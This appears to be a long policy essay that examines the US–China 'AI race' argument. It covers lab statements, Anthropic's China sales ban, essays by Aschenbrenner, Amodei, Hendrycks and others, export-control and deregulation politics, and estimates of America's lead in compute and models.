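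In August 2025 Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million. According to Transformer, part of its purpose is to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Brockman may have changed his mind about China since 2018, or he may think the policies he opposes would do little for safety. Either way, someone who joined OpenAI because of its promise to stay out of a close race would now see the person who wrote that promise funding a campaign to keep the US ahead.

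Meta also uses China to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors two years after a jog around Tiananmen Square that Transformer calls a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the AI race with China. The group's chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to "surge ahead".

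Meta's conduct fits this argument poorly. Werner pointed out in 2024 that the company was publishing the weights of models at or near the frontier, which Chinese labs could build on. Meta could reply that free American models encourage other countries to depend on American technology, and Lehane made that case for open models in general. But if a few months of Chinese progress are dangerous enough to rule out state safety laws, they should also count against giving Chinese labs a strong model for free.

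### Anthropic's founding and its customer ban

Dario Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a conversation from early 2025, he said they had seen AI models improve predictably as developers used more computation and data. They expected huge consequences for the economy and national security, and did not think OpenAI's leaders took the need for care seriously enough. They reasoned that if such systems were coming anyway, careful people should be among those building them. Amodei described the following four years as a "side-by-side experiment" between the two approaches.

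When the interviewer raised the cynical view that the mission was just marketing, Amodei answered with examples of restraint. Before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic had delayed the first version of its model, Claude, by about six months because it was unsure about the model's safety and did not want to "kick off a race". Amodei thought the delay had hurt the company commercially but had set its culture. The delay is decent evidence that a lab with different founders behaves differently. It is also a good example of "if we don't, they will", because OpenAI released ChatGPT and the race began anyway.

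Amodei also said that until recently every company capable of making frontier models had been American. DeepSeek, whose R1 model appeared in January 2025, was the first Chinese lab to match their engineering. By his account, Anthropic therefore spent its first four years racing only against other American companies. He thought laws could impose some restraint on companies in the United States and allied countries, but he found it hard to imagine the American and Chinese governments slowing down significantly. He still supported talks with Beijing, and thought a narrow agreement might be possible if strong evidence appeared that AI systems were about to act against human interests.

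On 4 September 2025, Anthropic barred any company more than 50 per cent owned by firms based in China or another unsupported region, wherever it operated. It had already barred customers in China, but Chinese companies were getting round this through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic said in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese law could force such customers to share data or help the intelligence services. It said they could also use Claude to improve their own models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, and then compete with American and allied companies.

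An executive told the Financial Times that Anthropic's ban on sales to Chinese firms would cost it "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Anthropic gave up this money for its stated reason, which is better evidence of sincerity than anything in OpenAI's 2025 submission, where every request suited OpenAI. But the ban also made it harder for Chinese rivals to copy Claude, and Anthropic could afford the loss because it had just raised $13 billion.

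Anthropic's head of national security told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December that the company's ban on sales to Chinese companies put national security "ahead of our near-term profit interest" (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Chhabra asked Congress and the administration to consider similar restrictions for the whole industry. These would suit Anthropic because its competitors would lose the same customers, but someone who cared only about security would ask for them too, because a Chinese company that cannot buy from Anthropic could otherwise go to another American lab.

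Chhabra had been a technology adviser in the Biden White House and, according to WIRED, was one of the people behind the 2022 chip controls. He told the senators that the Biden administration had moved too slowly and that America should keep "as large of a lead as possible", the phrase Jake Sullivan had used three years earlier. He called advanced chips and the tools to make them "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. He wanted Washington to refuse sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 and to stop allied companies from servicing Chinese chip factories.

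Chhabra said little in this testimony about the danger from Anthropic's own models. He mentioned misalignment mainly as a problem that Chinese labs publish too little about. His main example of a present threat was a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Anthropic's coding tool to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI carrying out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The emphasis on China is understandable given the hearing's subject, but the attackers were using an American model, so the American lead had supplied this capability rather than kept it from them. Chhabra, however, concluded that the answer was better AI for defence.

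### The case for a 12–24 month lead

Anthropic set out its full argument on 14 May 2026 in *2028*, which describes two possible worlds in that year. By then, the company expects AI to be transforming economies and the balance of power. In one world, the United States has a large and growing lead, and in the other, China is only a few months behind. Its argument starts from the claim that the political system in which the best AI first appears will shape the rules for using it.

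The first danger is repression. Dictators have always needed people to watch, report on and arrest others, and those people can refuse or be too few. Powerful AI could do much of this work. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications, and to China's exports of such technology to other autocratic governments. Better AI would make this surveillance cheaper and more thorough.

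The second is military. Anthropic says that the Chinese army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that a government could deploy a new AI capability within weeks. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, which it had released to selected partners in April and which can find and chain together software vulnerabilities without human help. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone fixed the flaws.

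Anthropic expects a country's lead in AI to grow, because more compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and because AI models are increasingly used to build their successors. It therefore treats 2026 as a brief opportunity. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington stops chip smuggling, blocks Chinese labs from using American chips in foreign data centres, and acts against distillation. OpenAI and Google, the rival OpenAI's founders set out to beat, have also publicly condemned distillation.

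The remaining step concerns safety and is the most likely to persuade safety-motivated staff. Anthropic argues that if Chinese labs are level or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models quickly and skip careful testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It says a large lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules and give Washington more influence over Chinese safety practices, which Anthropic considers worse than American ones.

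This fits Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, in which a well-informed leader takes only as much care over safety as its lead allows. Two of Anthropic's three policy requests would widen America's lead by holding China back, without requiring any American lab to go faster, so someone who wanted American labs to slow down could support both. The third is to promote exports of American AI.

Even with a lead over China, American labs would still face pressure from each other, because they share the frontier in Anthropic's good scenario. If China were far behind, it might be easier to pass a law binding all the American labs, but none of the paper's three requests would restrain an American developer.

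Anthropic also doesn't say that anyone would use the lead to delay a model. In the good scenario the lead is still growing in 2028, which one would not expect if American labs were using it to proceed more cautiously. The bad scenario closely resembles the present. Chinese models are a few months behind in that scenario, and Anthropic estimates in the same paper that the current American lead is several months or more. If a close race weakens safety, it is probably weakening safety at American labs now, including Anthropic.

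Much also depends on how Beijing would respond to falling far behind. Anthropic expects American superiority to deter aggression and lead China to negotiate. But Katzke and Futerman warn that a rival might strike first, and Werner thinks China could target the supply of advanced chips, including through military action against Taiwan.

Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won, and prefers to speak of a continuing contest. The correction is sensible, but it is in tension with the claim that 2026 may be a "breakaway opportunity". A year's delay matters less if the contest has no end. But if an early lead in compute compounds until nobody can catch up, the contest has something like a finish line, even if nobody can say exactly where it is.

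### Selling chips to the rival

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, also says that America should win, but it wants the opposite policy on chips. It has called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made a similar case. He thought it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for Washington to give China a reason to build its own. Chhabra answered that American chips would fill the gaps in China's industry until it was strong enough to compete without them, as he thought had happened with 5G telephone networks.

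Nvidia and Anthropic each support a policy that suits their business, so their motives are no guide to which company is right. Nvidia wants to sell to Chinese labs, and Anthropic competes with them. Anthropic might also benefit from having fewer rival buyers for chips, because it needs so many itself. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

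They mostly disagree about timing. If AGI is a few years away and gives its owner a decisive advantage, denying China chips for those years could be very valuable, even if Nvidia loses a market and China's chipmakers benefit later. Amodei granted in 2025 that controls might stimulate Chinese chipmaking, but he expected China to need ten or twenty years to catch up, and thought the next ten would decide who dominated AI. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy, as electricity did, having the world's companies build on American chips looks more valuable. Several of Trump's officials doubt that AGI is near, which helps explain why his administration has been less consistent about chip controls than its predecessor, even though it constantly talks about beating China.

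### What Anthropic told investors

In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document an American company must publish before selling shares to the public. China appears there mostly as a threat to revenue. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the company warns that stricter regulation in the West could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster. It also warns that Washington might stop it from serving customers linked to China, which would shrink its market. Less than a year earlier, Chhabra had asked Congress to consider such a restriction. The two statements are compatible because a company has to warn investors about policies that could cost it money, including ones it supports.

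Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the filing also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz found these passages brief and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors that its business will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it will otherwise accept pacing (deliberately limiting how fast AI advances) only if the rest of the industry does too. In this version of the argument, the rivals are competing businesses, as Google was for Altman in 2015, and by Anthropic's own account of the frontier, the closest of them are American.

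## Policy essays and government speech

AI companies usually made the race argument briefly and attached a request to it. A few essays from 2023 to 2026 make the case at greater length, with steps that a reader can check. Investors, lab leaders and a former lab employee wrote most of them, mainly for Washington. President Biden's chip controls came eight months before the earliest of these essays. The essays added a reason to treat the controls as part of a contest over AGI, and a list of further things for the government to do.

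### If AI is harmless

In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, published an essay against regulating such companies for safety. As Wladawsky-Berger (2023) recounts, Andreessen thought AI had no goals of its own and was no more likely than a toaster to decide to kill people. The greatest risk, in his view, was that "China wins global AI dominance", because its government saw AI as a way to control the population and intended to spread that use around the world. According to Fortune's *Marc Andreessen blasts AI moral panic* (2023), he ended by calling on companies, scientists and governments to pursue "absolute global dominance" for Western AI.

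Andreessen's argument is good if AI can't get out of control, which he assumes from the start. In the worked example above, if racing adds no danger, it is the better choice for any *h* above zero. Because of that assumption, the essay is unlikely to persuade safety-motivated staff, who took their jobs because they believe the danger is real. An argument could persuade them only if it started by granting that AI might go badly wrong.

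### From short timelines to a state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner made that argument a year later in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published on 4 June 2024. In it, he argues step by step from a technical forecast to a government takeover of AGI research. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, until the company dismissed him that spring.

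Aschenbrenner forecast that AGI would arrive by 2027 if trends in compute and algorithms continued. AGI would then automate AI research and soon produce superintelligence. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he used the Gulf War of 1991 to explain what this would mean for armies. An American-led coalition, with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 3,000. If superintelligence could do decades of weapons research in a few years, a lead of one to three years in AI could give a country as large a military advantage as the coalition had. Aschenbrenner thought it might even let that country find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons.

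He expected China to be able to compete despite the chip controls. It could already make 7-nanometre chips, which he thought gave perhaps a half or a third of the performance of Nvidia's for the same money. In a decade it had also added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. American labs had better algorithms, and he thought this advantage might soon be equivalent to having a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger. But their security was so poor that China could steal the algorithms.

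Aschenbrenner's case relies heavily on the threat of China stealing American research. That threat is a poor reason to go faster, since faster American research would then speed up China too. He did demand that the labs secure their secrets immediately. A researcher who accepted the whole chapter would have a better reason to work on security than to make the next model more capable.

Under Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" part of the lead for safety, a lab might have to pause for six months during the leap to superintelligence to make sure it could control its systems. He thought a country two years ahead could do this, but one only two months ahead would be too afraid to try.

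He dismissed a safety treaty as "fanciful". He argued that Cold War arms control was stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building some more gained little, whereas a country that cheated on an AI treaty and gained a few months might win everything. He therefore wanted America to get clearly ahead, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if it accepted limits. He thought China would agree because it would know it had lost. But he warns in a footnote that countries will have a strong incentive to disable a rival's data centres before the rival's lead becomes permanent. A government that knew it was about to lose might do that instead of negotiating.

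The last step, set out in *IV. The Project*, was a state project to build superintelligence. Aschenbrenner found it "insane" that Washington would let a San Francisco start-up develop it. He argued that only the government could protect the work from Chinese spies, and he did not want a chief executive to command what amounted to a weapon. He thought ordinary regulation would be too slow for a situation that changed weekly. By 2027 or 2028, he expected the leading labs to have merged more or less voluntarily into a national effort, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site. He called this mainly a prediction, but also the only sane option.

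The rest of Aschenbrenner's argument depends on his forecast that AGI will come soon, and Kannegieter (2024) replied in Lawfare that the assumptions behind the date needed more scrutiny. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, later compared the predictions with events and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner had expected the US government to tighten security as AI improved, but it loosened export controls.

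Still, the idea of a state project spread quickly. In September 2024 Ivanka Trump recommended the essay to her followers. In November the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI its top recommendation. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who later became an under secretary of state, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely found no evidence for that claim in the commission's report. This was a serious gap, because the crash programme the commission proposed might itself persuade China to start one.

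The documents soon began to cite one another. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a paper about protecting a US superintelligence programme from Chinese espionage and sabotage, cites the commission's annual report, a post by Ivanka Trump and *Situational Awareness* in its early footnotes. The post is a recommendation of *Situational Awareness*, so the two are not separate authorities.

### Rivalry without a dash for dominance

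*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, advised against a Manhattan Project for AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. Schmidt, who chaired the 2021 commission on AI, and Wang, who ran Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts, had both previously urged America to win the AI race. In January 2025, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Wang told the new president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War", Transformer reports.

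Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought China would notice an American crash programme, because the data centres would be too big to hide. If China expected the programme to leave it at America's mercy, it would try to stop the programme, first by hacking the training runs and, if that failed, by bombing the data centres. America would do the same to a Chinese programme. They called this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and thought something like it already existed. They advised making the stand-off stable, keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, and competing with China in chipmaking and military uses of AI.

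So someone can regard China as a dangerous rival, want a stronger America, and still think a sprint to superintelligence would be a mistake. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept most of the race argument's claims about China but reject its fifth premise, that going faster removes at least as much danger as it adds.

Their alternative also has problems. Each side must be able to tell how close the other is, but satellite photographs of data centres don't reveal improvements in algorithms. Neither side has announced how much progress would provoke an attack. If one government sabotaged the other's work as a warning, the other could take it as the start of a war.

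### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Lab leaders preferred to talk about alliances. In July 2024 Sam Altman wrote in the Washington Post that either a democratic or an authoritarian vision of AI would prevail, and that there was no third option. He asked for better security, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set safety norms. This is the version of the race argument that warns of authoritarian control of AI. Altman was also asking for things that OpenAI needed, and offering to be governed by institutions that did not yet exist.

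Dario Amodei has developed the case at much greater length. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, he took up an "entente" strategy, which he credited to a RAND draft. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, expand its AI quickly, and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to its adversaries. It would then use the military superiority it gained from AI as a threat, and offer a share of the economic benefits to countries that supported democracy. He hoped the coalition would grow until its remaining opponents gave up.

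Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns for AI safety, answered the same month in *The Hopium Wars*. He thought neither America nor China would end up in charge after an AGI race, and that "the only winners will be machines". The entente assumes that whoever builds AGI first will be able to control it, but Tegmark thought humanity was much closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He wanted each government to protect itself by banning uncontrollable systems on its own territory, and to develop AI tools that people can control. This would take less trust than a treaty, since a country that thinks AGI would destroy it has no reason to build AGI even if its rival does.

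Amodei and Tegmark disagree mainly about how hard it will be to control AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei calls misalignment a real risk but denies that first principles make it probable. Someone who agrees with him can see the entente as a gamble with decent odds, while someone who agrees with Tegmark would expect even a large American lead to end in catastrophe. Tegmark has since described two camps among people who work on AI safety. One wants to "race to superintelligence safely", arguing that somebody will build it anyway and that it had better be their own side.

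On 6 January 2025, two weeks before Trump took office, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025) argued in the Wall Street Journal that the new president had a chance to establish a "historic advantage" for America and the free world. Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. The article made the case for strong export controls, the entente's central policy, to an administration that had little interest in Biden's reasons for them.

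After DeepSeek released R1, many people concluded that the export controls had failed. Amodei disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He guessed that the cost of training a model of any given ability was falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek had roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months older, so most of its savings were to be expected. Companies also spend such savings on training better models, so the demand for chips keeps growing.

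DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips, and thought it would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $100 billion. This is a good answer to people who treated one strong Chinese model as proof that export controls were useless, because controls that let some chips through can still matter when Chinese developers need at least twenty times as many.

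Amodei's claims about the stakes are less secure. He thought that if China got the chips, it could put more of its talent and industry into military uses and take a commanding lead, even if the two countries started out equal. If it didn't, only America and its allies would have the most powerful AI, and he said only that they might use it to make their lead permanent. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* made the obvious objection that an American AI dystopia may be preferable to a Chinese one, but those aren't the only choices.

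In an interview with ChinaTalk soon afterwards, Amodei tried to reconcile his fear of the race with the need to stay ahead of China. He agreed with opponents of American AI laws that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down, calling their argument "absolutely correct". But he said America could stay ahead by holding China back rather than by speeding up, which would leave more time for care. If export controls put America two years ahead, labs could perhaps spend six months of that lead making their systems safe, though he admitted that the plan might be futile.

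In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that even if every company in the democracies stopped development, the autocracies would continue, and he saw no way to make them stop. He thought a "slight moderation" was possible because chip controls would set China back by years, giving the democracies room to slow down slightly.

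Amodei also ranked the groups he feared might use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second. He included AI companies too, which he admitted was awkward because he runs one. He wanted to forbid democratic governments from using AI for domestic mass surveillance or propaganda. Amodei deserves credit for addressing the danger that an American winner of the race could abuse AI, but his answer relies on governments obeying these limits while they hold technology that could help them seize power.

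Current Affairs called Amodei's view of world politics, with good democracies on one side and bad autocracies on the other, "shockingly simplistic", and pointed out that he was handing the technology to an American military under a president who had just invaded a country. A government's treatment of its own people is a poor guide to whether it will attack others, so China's surveillance of its citizens does not by itself show that it would use AI for conquest. Amodei's case for beating China depends on the dangers of both repression and conquest, but most of his evidence is about repression within China, though he could cite the threat to Taiwan as evidence of the danger of conquest.

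By June 2026 his advice on regulation had changed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he asked Congress for a regime modelled on aviation safety. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. He attributed the change to new evidence, above all the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

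The part of the essay about these rules doesn't mention China. Early the previous year, he had agreed that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down. Now he was asking for binding rules, although by his own account in January, American policymakers had largely rejected the chip controls he wanted alongside them. He may have decided that a few weeks of testing would shorten the American lead only slightly, or that the danger had grown enough to justify giving up some of that lead. The most prominent user of the race argument had stopped treating it as a reason to avoid regulation, and that autumn he went further and called for a slowdown.

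He did not change his views on geopolitics. He wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He still wanted a coalition that shared chips among its members and denied them to adversaries.

### From stopping China to selling to the world

Officials in the Biden administration reasoned similarly, and some of them knew the essayists. Amodei thanked Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, for comments on one of his essays, and Jason Matheny, one of the people behind the 2022 controls, for comments on another. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar, Schmidt and Matheny, 2024) urged America to work with its allies to secure a "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Several people were both essayists and officials, so the reasoning didn't simply pass from one group to the other.

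The controls grew tighter for two years. The 2022 rules restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast data exchange, so Nvidia made a version that exchanged data more slowly, the H800, which it could legally sell to China. Washington banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023. In January 2025 it added the "diffusion rule", which limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, partly to stop Chinese companies from getting them through intermediaries. According to Transformer, Axios reporters wrote that month that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China".

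The Biden administration mostly presented AI safety and American leadership as goals that supported each other. In his farewell address, Biden warned that AI could produce new threats without safeguards and said in the same passage that the United States, not China, must lead its development. The Trump administration used leadership as a reason to remove safeguards. Trump's January 2025 order on AI described Biden's requirements as a threat to American technological leadership. In Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that worrying about safety would not win the future. He also warned them against working with authoritarian regimes.

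The July 2025 Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, opens with the claim that America is racing other countries for "global dominance" in AI. But it uses "race" in a different sense from Aschenbrenner or Amodei. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on "the American technology stack, rather than China's", meaning American chips, models and software together.

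These two ideas of winning lead to opposite policies on chips, as in the dispute between Anthropic and Nvidia. An official who expects AGI soon wants to keep advanced chips from China, while one who expects AI to spread gradually wants to win customers before the Chinese chipmaker Huawei does. The Trump administration scrapped the diffusion rule in May 2025. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China if the US government received a share of the revenue.

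Amodei compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. The comparison works only if AI is like a nuclear weapon, which Krishnan and Sacks dispute.

The same reasoning changed the debate about publishing model weights. The fear of helping China had earlier counted against releasing powerful models, but competition with China also became an argument for releasing them. In April 2026 Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner at a16z, blamed Biden's officials for having "played Manhattan Project with closed models" while Chinese developers won over the world's programmers with open ones, and concluded that America needed to compete in open models (*Ben Horowitz*, 2026).

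The two ideas share a vocabulary, which is awkward for safety-motivated staff. Officials who said in 2025 that America must win the AI race often didn't believe AGI was coming, though that was why the race seemed so important to people in the labs. A researcher who worked on capabilities so that a careful America would reach AGI first was doing it for a government that was selling chips to China and partly doubted AGI was coming.

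### China as a reason not to regulate

Both ideas are used to oppose domestic regulation. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

California's SB 1047, the safety-testing bill that OpenAI later criticised, was an early target of the China argument. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that asked Californians to lobby against the bill and warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but his main stated objection was that it selected models by their size and cost instead of by how dangerous their use was. The veto is therefore weak evidence that the China argument worked.

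The industry then tried to stop state laws altogether. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of Trump's budget bill. Supporters warned that America would lose to China without it. Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing that month by saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without "European-style regulations" (quoted in Abiri, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). At the hearing the leading Democrat, Maria Cantwell, agreed that "we want to win against China", and Altman asked for sensible regulation "that does not slow us down".

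Yet in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Almost all senators wanted to beat China but decided that this didn't require stopping states from regulating AI for a decade. The race argument is powerful in Washington, but politicians set it aside when it conflicts with something else they care about, such as states' rights or protecting children. In December, Trump tried again to limit state regulation with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

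Companies also tried to influence elections through super PACs, political funds that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't give money directly to candidates. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz had already launched Leading the Future, whose statement of purpose mentioned China. Meta set up two more, one to influence AI policy in California and another to support friendly candidates for state office. State legislators were the ones passing AI laws, although state politics has little to do with the Chinese military. Anthropic was spending on the opposing side, and in June 2026 Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's proposals on testing and lost jobs.

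Politicians also cited China to argue against international rules. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill in 2026 with two Chinese scientists to ask for cooperation on AI, the head of the Meta-funded American Edge Project accused lawmakers like him of walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

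### Each country as the other's excuse

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the anti-regulatory form of the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that developing AI a month faster does more for national security than any safety rule could, so a country should win first and fix problems later. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers down, and the lead improves security more than hasty deployment harms it.

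Abiri rejects all three. On a popular public ranking of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent in the thirteen months to February 2025, although America had about ten times as much computing infrastructure. If that advantage couldn't keep the lead from shrinking, dropping a few rules is unlikely to do so. Abiri also thinks that well-made rules often help an industry, because firms invest more when they know what the law requires. And hurried deployment gives more people, including America's enemies, tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

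Supporters of racing draw the opposite conclusion from the shrinking gap, that America can no longer risk any delay. Abiri answers that a lead of a few months matters little. This is persuasive for ordinary AI products, but it wouldn't persuade Aschenbrenner, who thinks a few months could be decisive once AI begins to improve itself. The argument therefore depends on whether he is right.

American politicians cite Chinese ambition as a reason to keep AI rules light, Chinese officials cite American hostility for the same purpose, and each country sees the other's decision as confirming its fears. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a strategic technology and that China must master advanced chips and basic software, though he also spoke of "unprecedented risks". At the UN in 2023, China's ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony.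 China's rules on generative AI, finished in July 2023, were less strict than the draft, which had included a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand for accuracy.

The loop also weakens international agreements. The US government has rejected a global pause because it expects authoritarian rivals to ignore one, and the Chinese government opposes any framework that might limit its progress. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, governments made only one firm commitment, which was to meet again.

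The American half of the loop is easy to document because American politicians often talk about China. The Chinese half is less certain, and Abiri concedes that the evidence for it is circumstantial because China's internal debates are closed. China softened its rules in 2023, a year and a half before Trump revoked Biden's order, so it wasn't copying American deregulation. Concern for its own companies would explain the change just as well. The rules it kept, including security assessments and algorithm registration, were stricter than anything Washington required, although much of their purpose is censorship.

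If Abiri is right that good rules put a country at little disadvantage, neither country gains much by dropping them, and the cycle of deregulation rests on a mistake both are making. That cycle would be easier to break than a true prisoner's dilemma, because either country could restore its rules without waiting for the other. If the disadvantage is large, the race argument is stronger, and each government does need to know what the other is doing.

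At least one account describes the loop from the Chinese side. Sacks, of New America, was in Shanghai for an AI conference in July 2025 when the White House released the Action Plan. At one meeting, a Chinese participant brought up the plan's opening line about global dominance and said it made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails.

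## How far ahead the United States is and what China is aiming at

Estimates from late 2026 put the best American models roughly six to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The United States also has somewhere between six and eleven times as much compute. People on both sides of the argument can cite these figures, because the lead in models looks small and the lead in compute looks large. Neither figure shows whether the Chinese government is trying to build AGI first.

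### A lead of months

One way to measure the American lead is to take the best Chinese model, find the first American model that performed about as well, and count the months between them. Amodei reasoned this way in January 2025, when he compared DeepSeek's work with American models seven to ten months older.

Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, published in Freedom Frequency on 12 November 2026, gave the American labs a lead of six to nine months. Two weeks later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months, as Washington tightened its rules on chips and distillation. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* put the lead at "several months or more", based on tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and long tasks that a model carries out by itself. These rough estimates are close to Amodei's,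 so the gap seems to have changed little in almost two years.

Benchmark scores can make the gap look much smaller. According to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, Anthropic's top model led its Chinese counterpart by only 2.7 per cent. But that percentage can't be read as a length of time, because if the best models are all near the top of a scale, the last few points may take months to gain.

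All these comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can test. OpenAI began training a much more powerful model in August 2026, so the US lead may be longer if unreleased models are counted. Chinese labs may be holding models back too, but they have less compute, so they are probably holding back less.

### A lead in compute

Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one. Wang puts it at about seven to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77 per cent of total capacity and China 12 per cent, a little over six to one. Anthropic cites a study forecasting that the ratio would be 11 to one if Washington tightened its chip restrictions.

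China's own factories supply little of its compute. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. In testimony that the Hudson Institute published in June 2026, David Feith gave a lower figure for 2026. He said Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the US total of about 6.89 million. His figure is probably lower because it compares Huawei with all American production, including the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

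Since Huawei makes so little, most of China's compute must come from elsewhere. Blablová and Rahman, in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, find that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips. They think Chinese hardware is catching up on several measures. Feith, however, warns that Nvidia's best chips, now five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China is "right behind us", but he also wants permission to sell to China, and the claim that China hardly needs American chips helps his case.

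### Why the two gaps differ

Models improve slowly as compute grows, so a ninefold advantage in compute can amount to a lead of only nine months. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that ten times as much compute is worth one to two years.

American labs also divide the country's compute among themselves. Parrack estimates that a leading US lab has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Alexander's conversion makes that a lead of about 6 to 13 months, and the lead Wang reports is at the lower end of this range.

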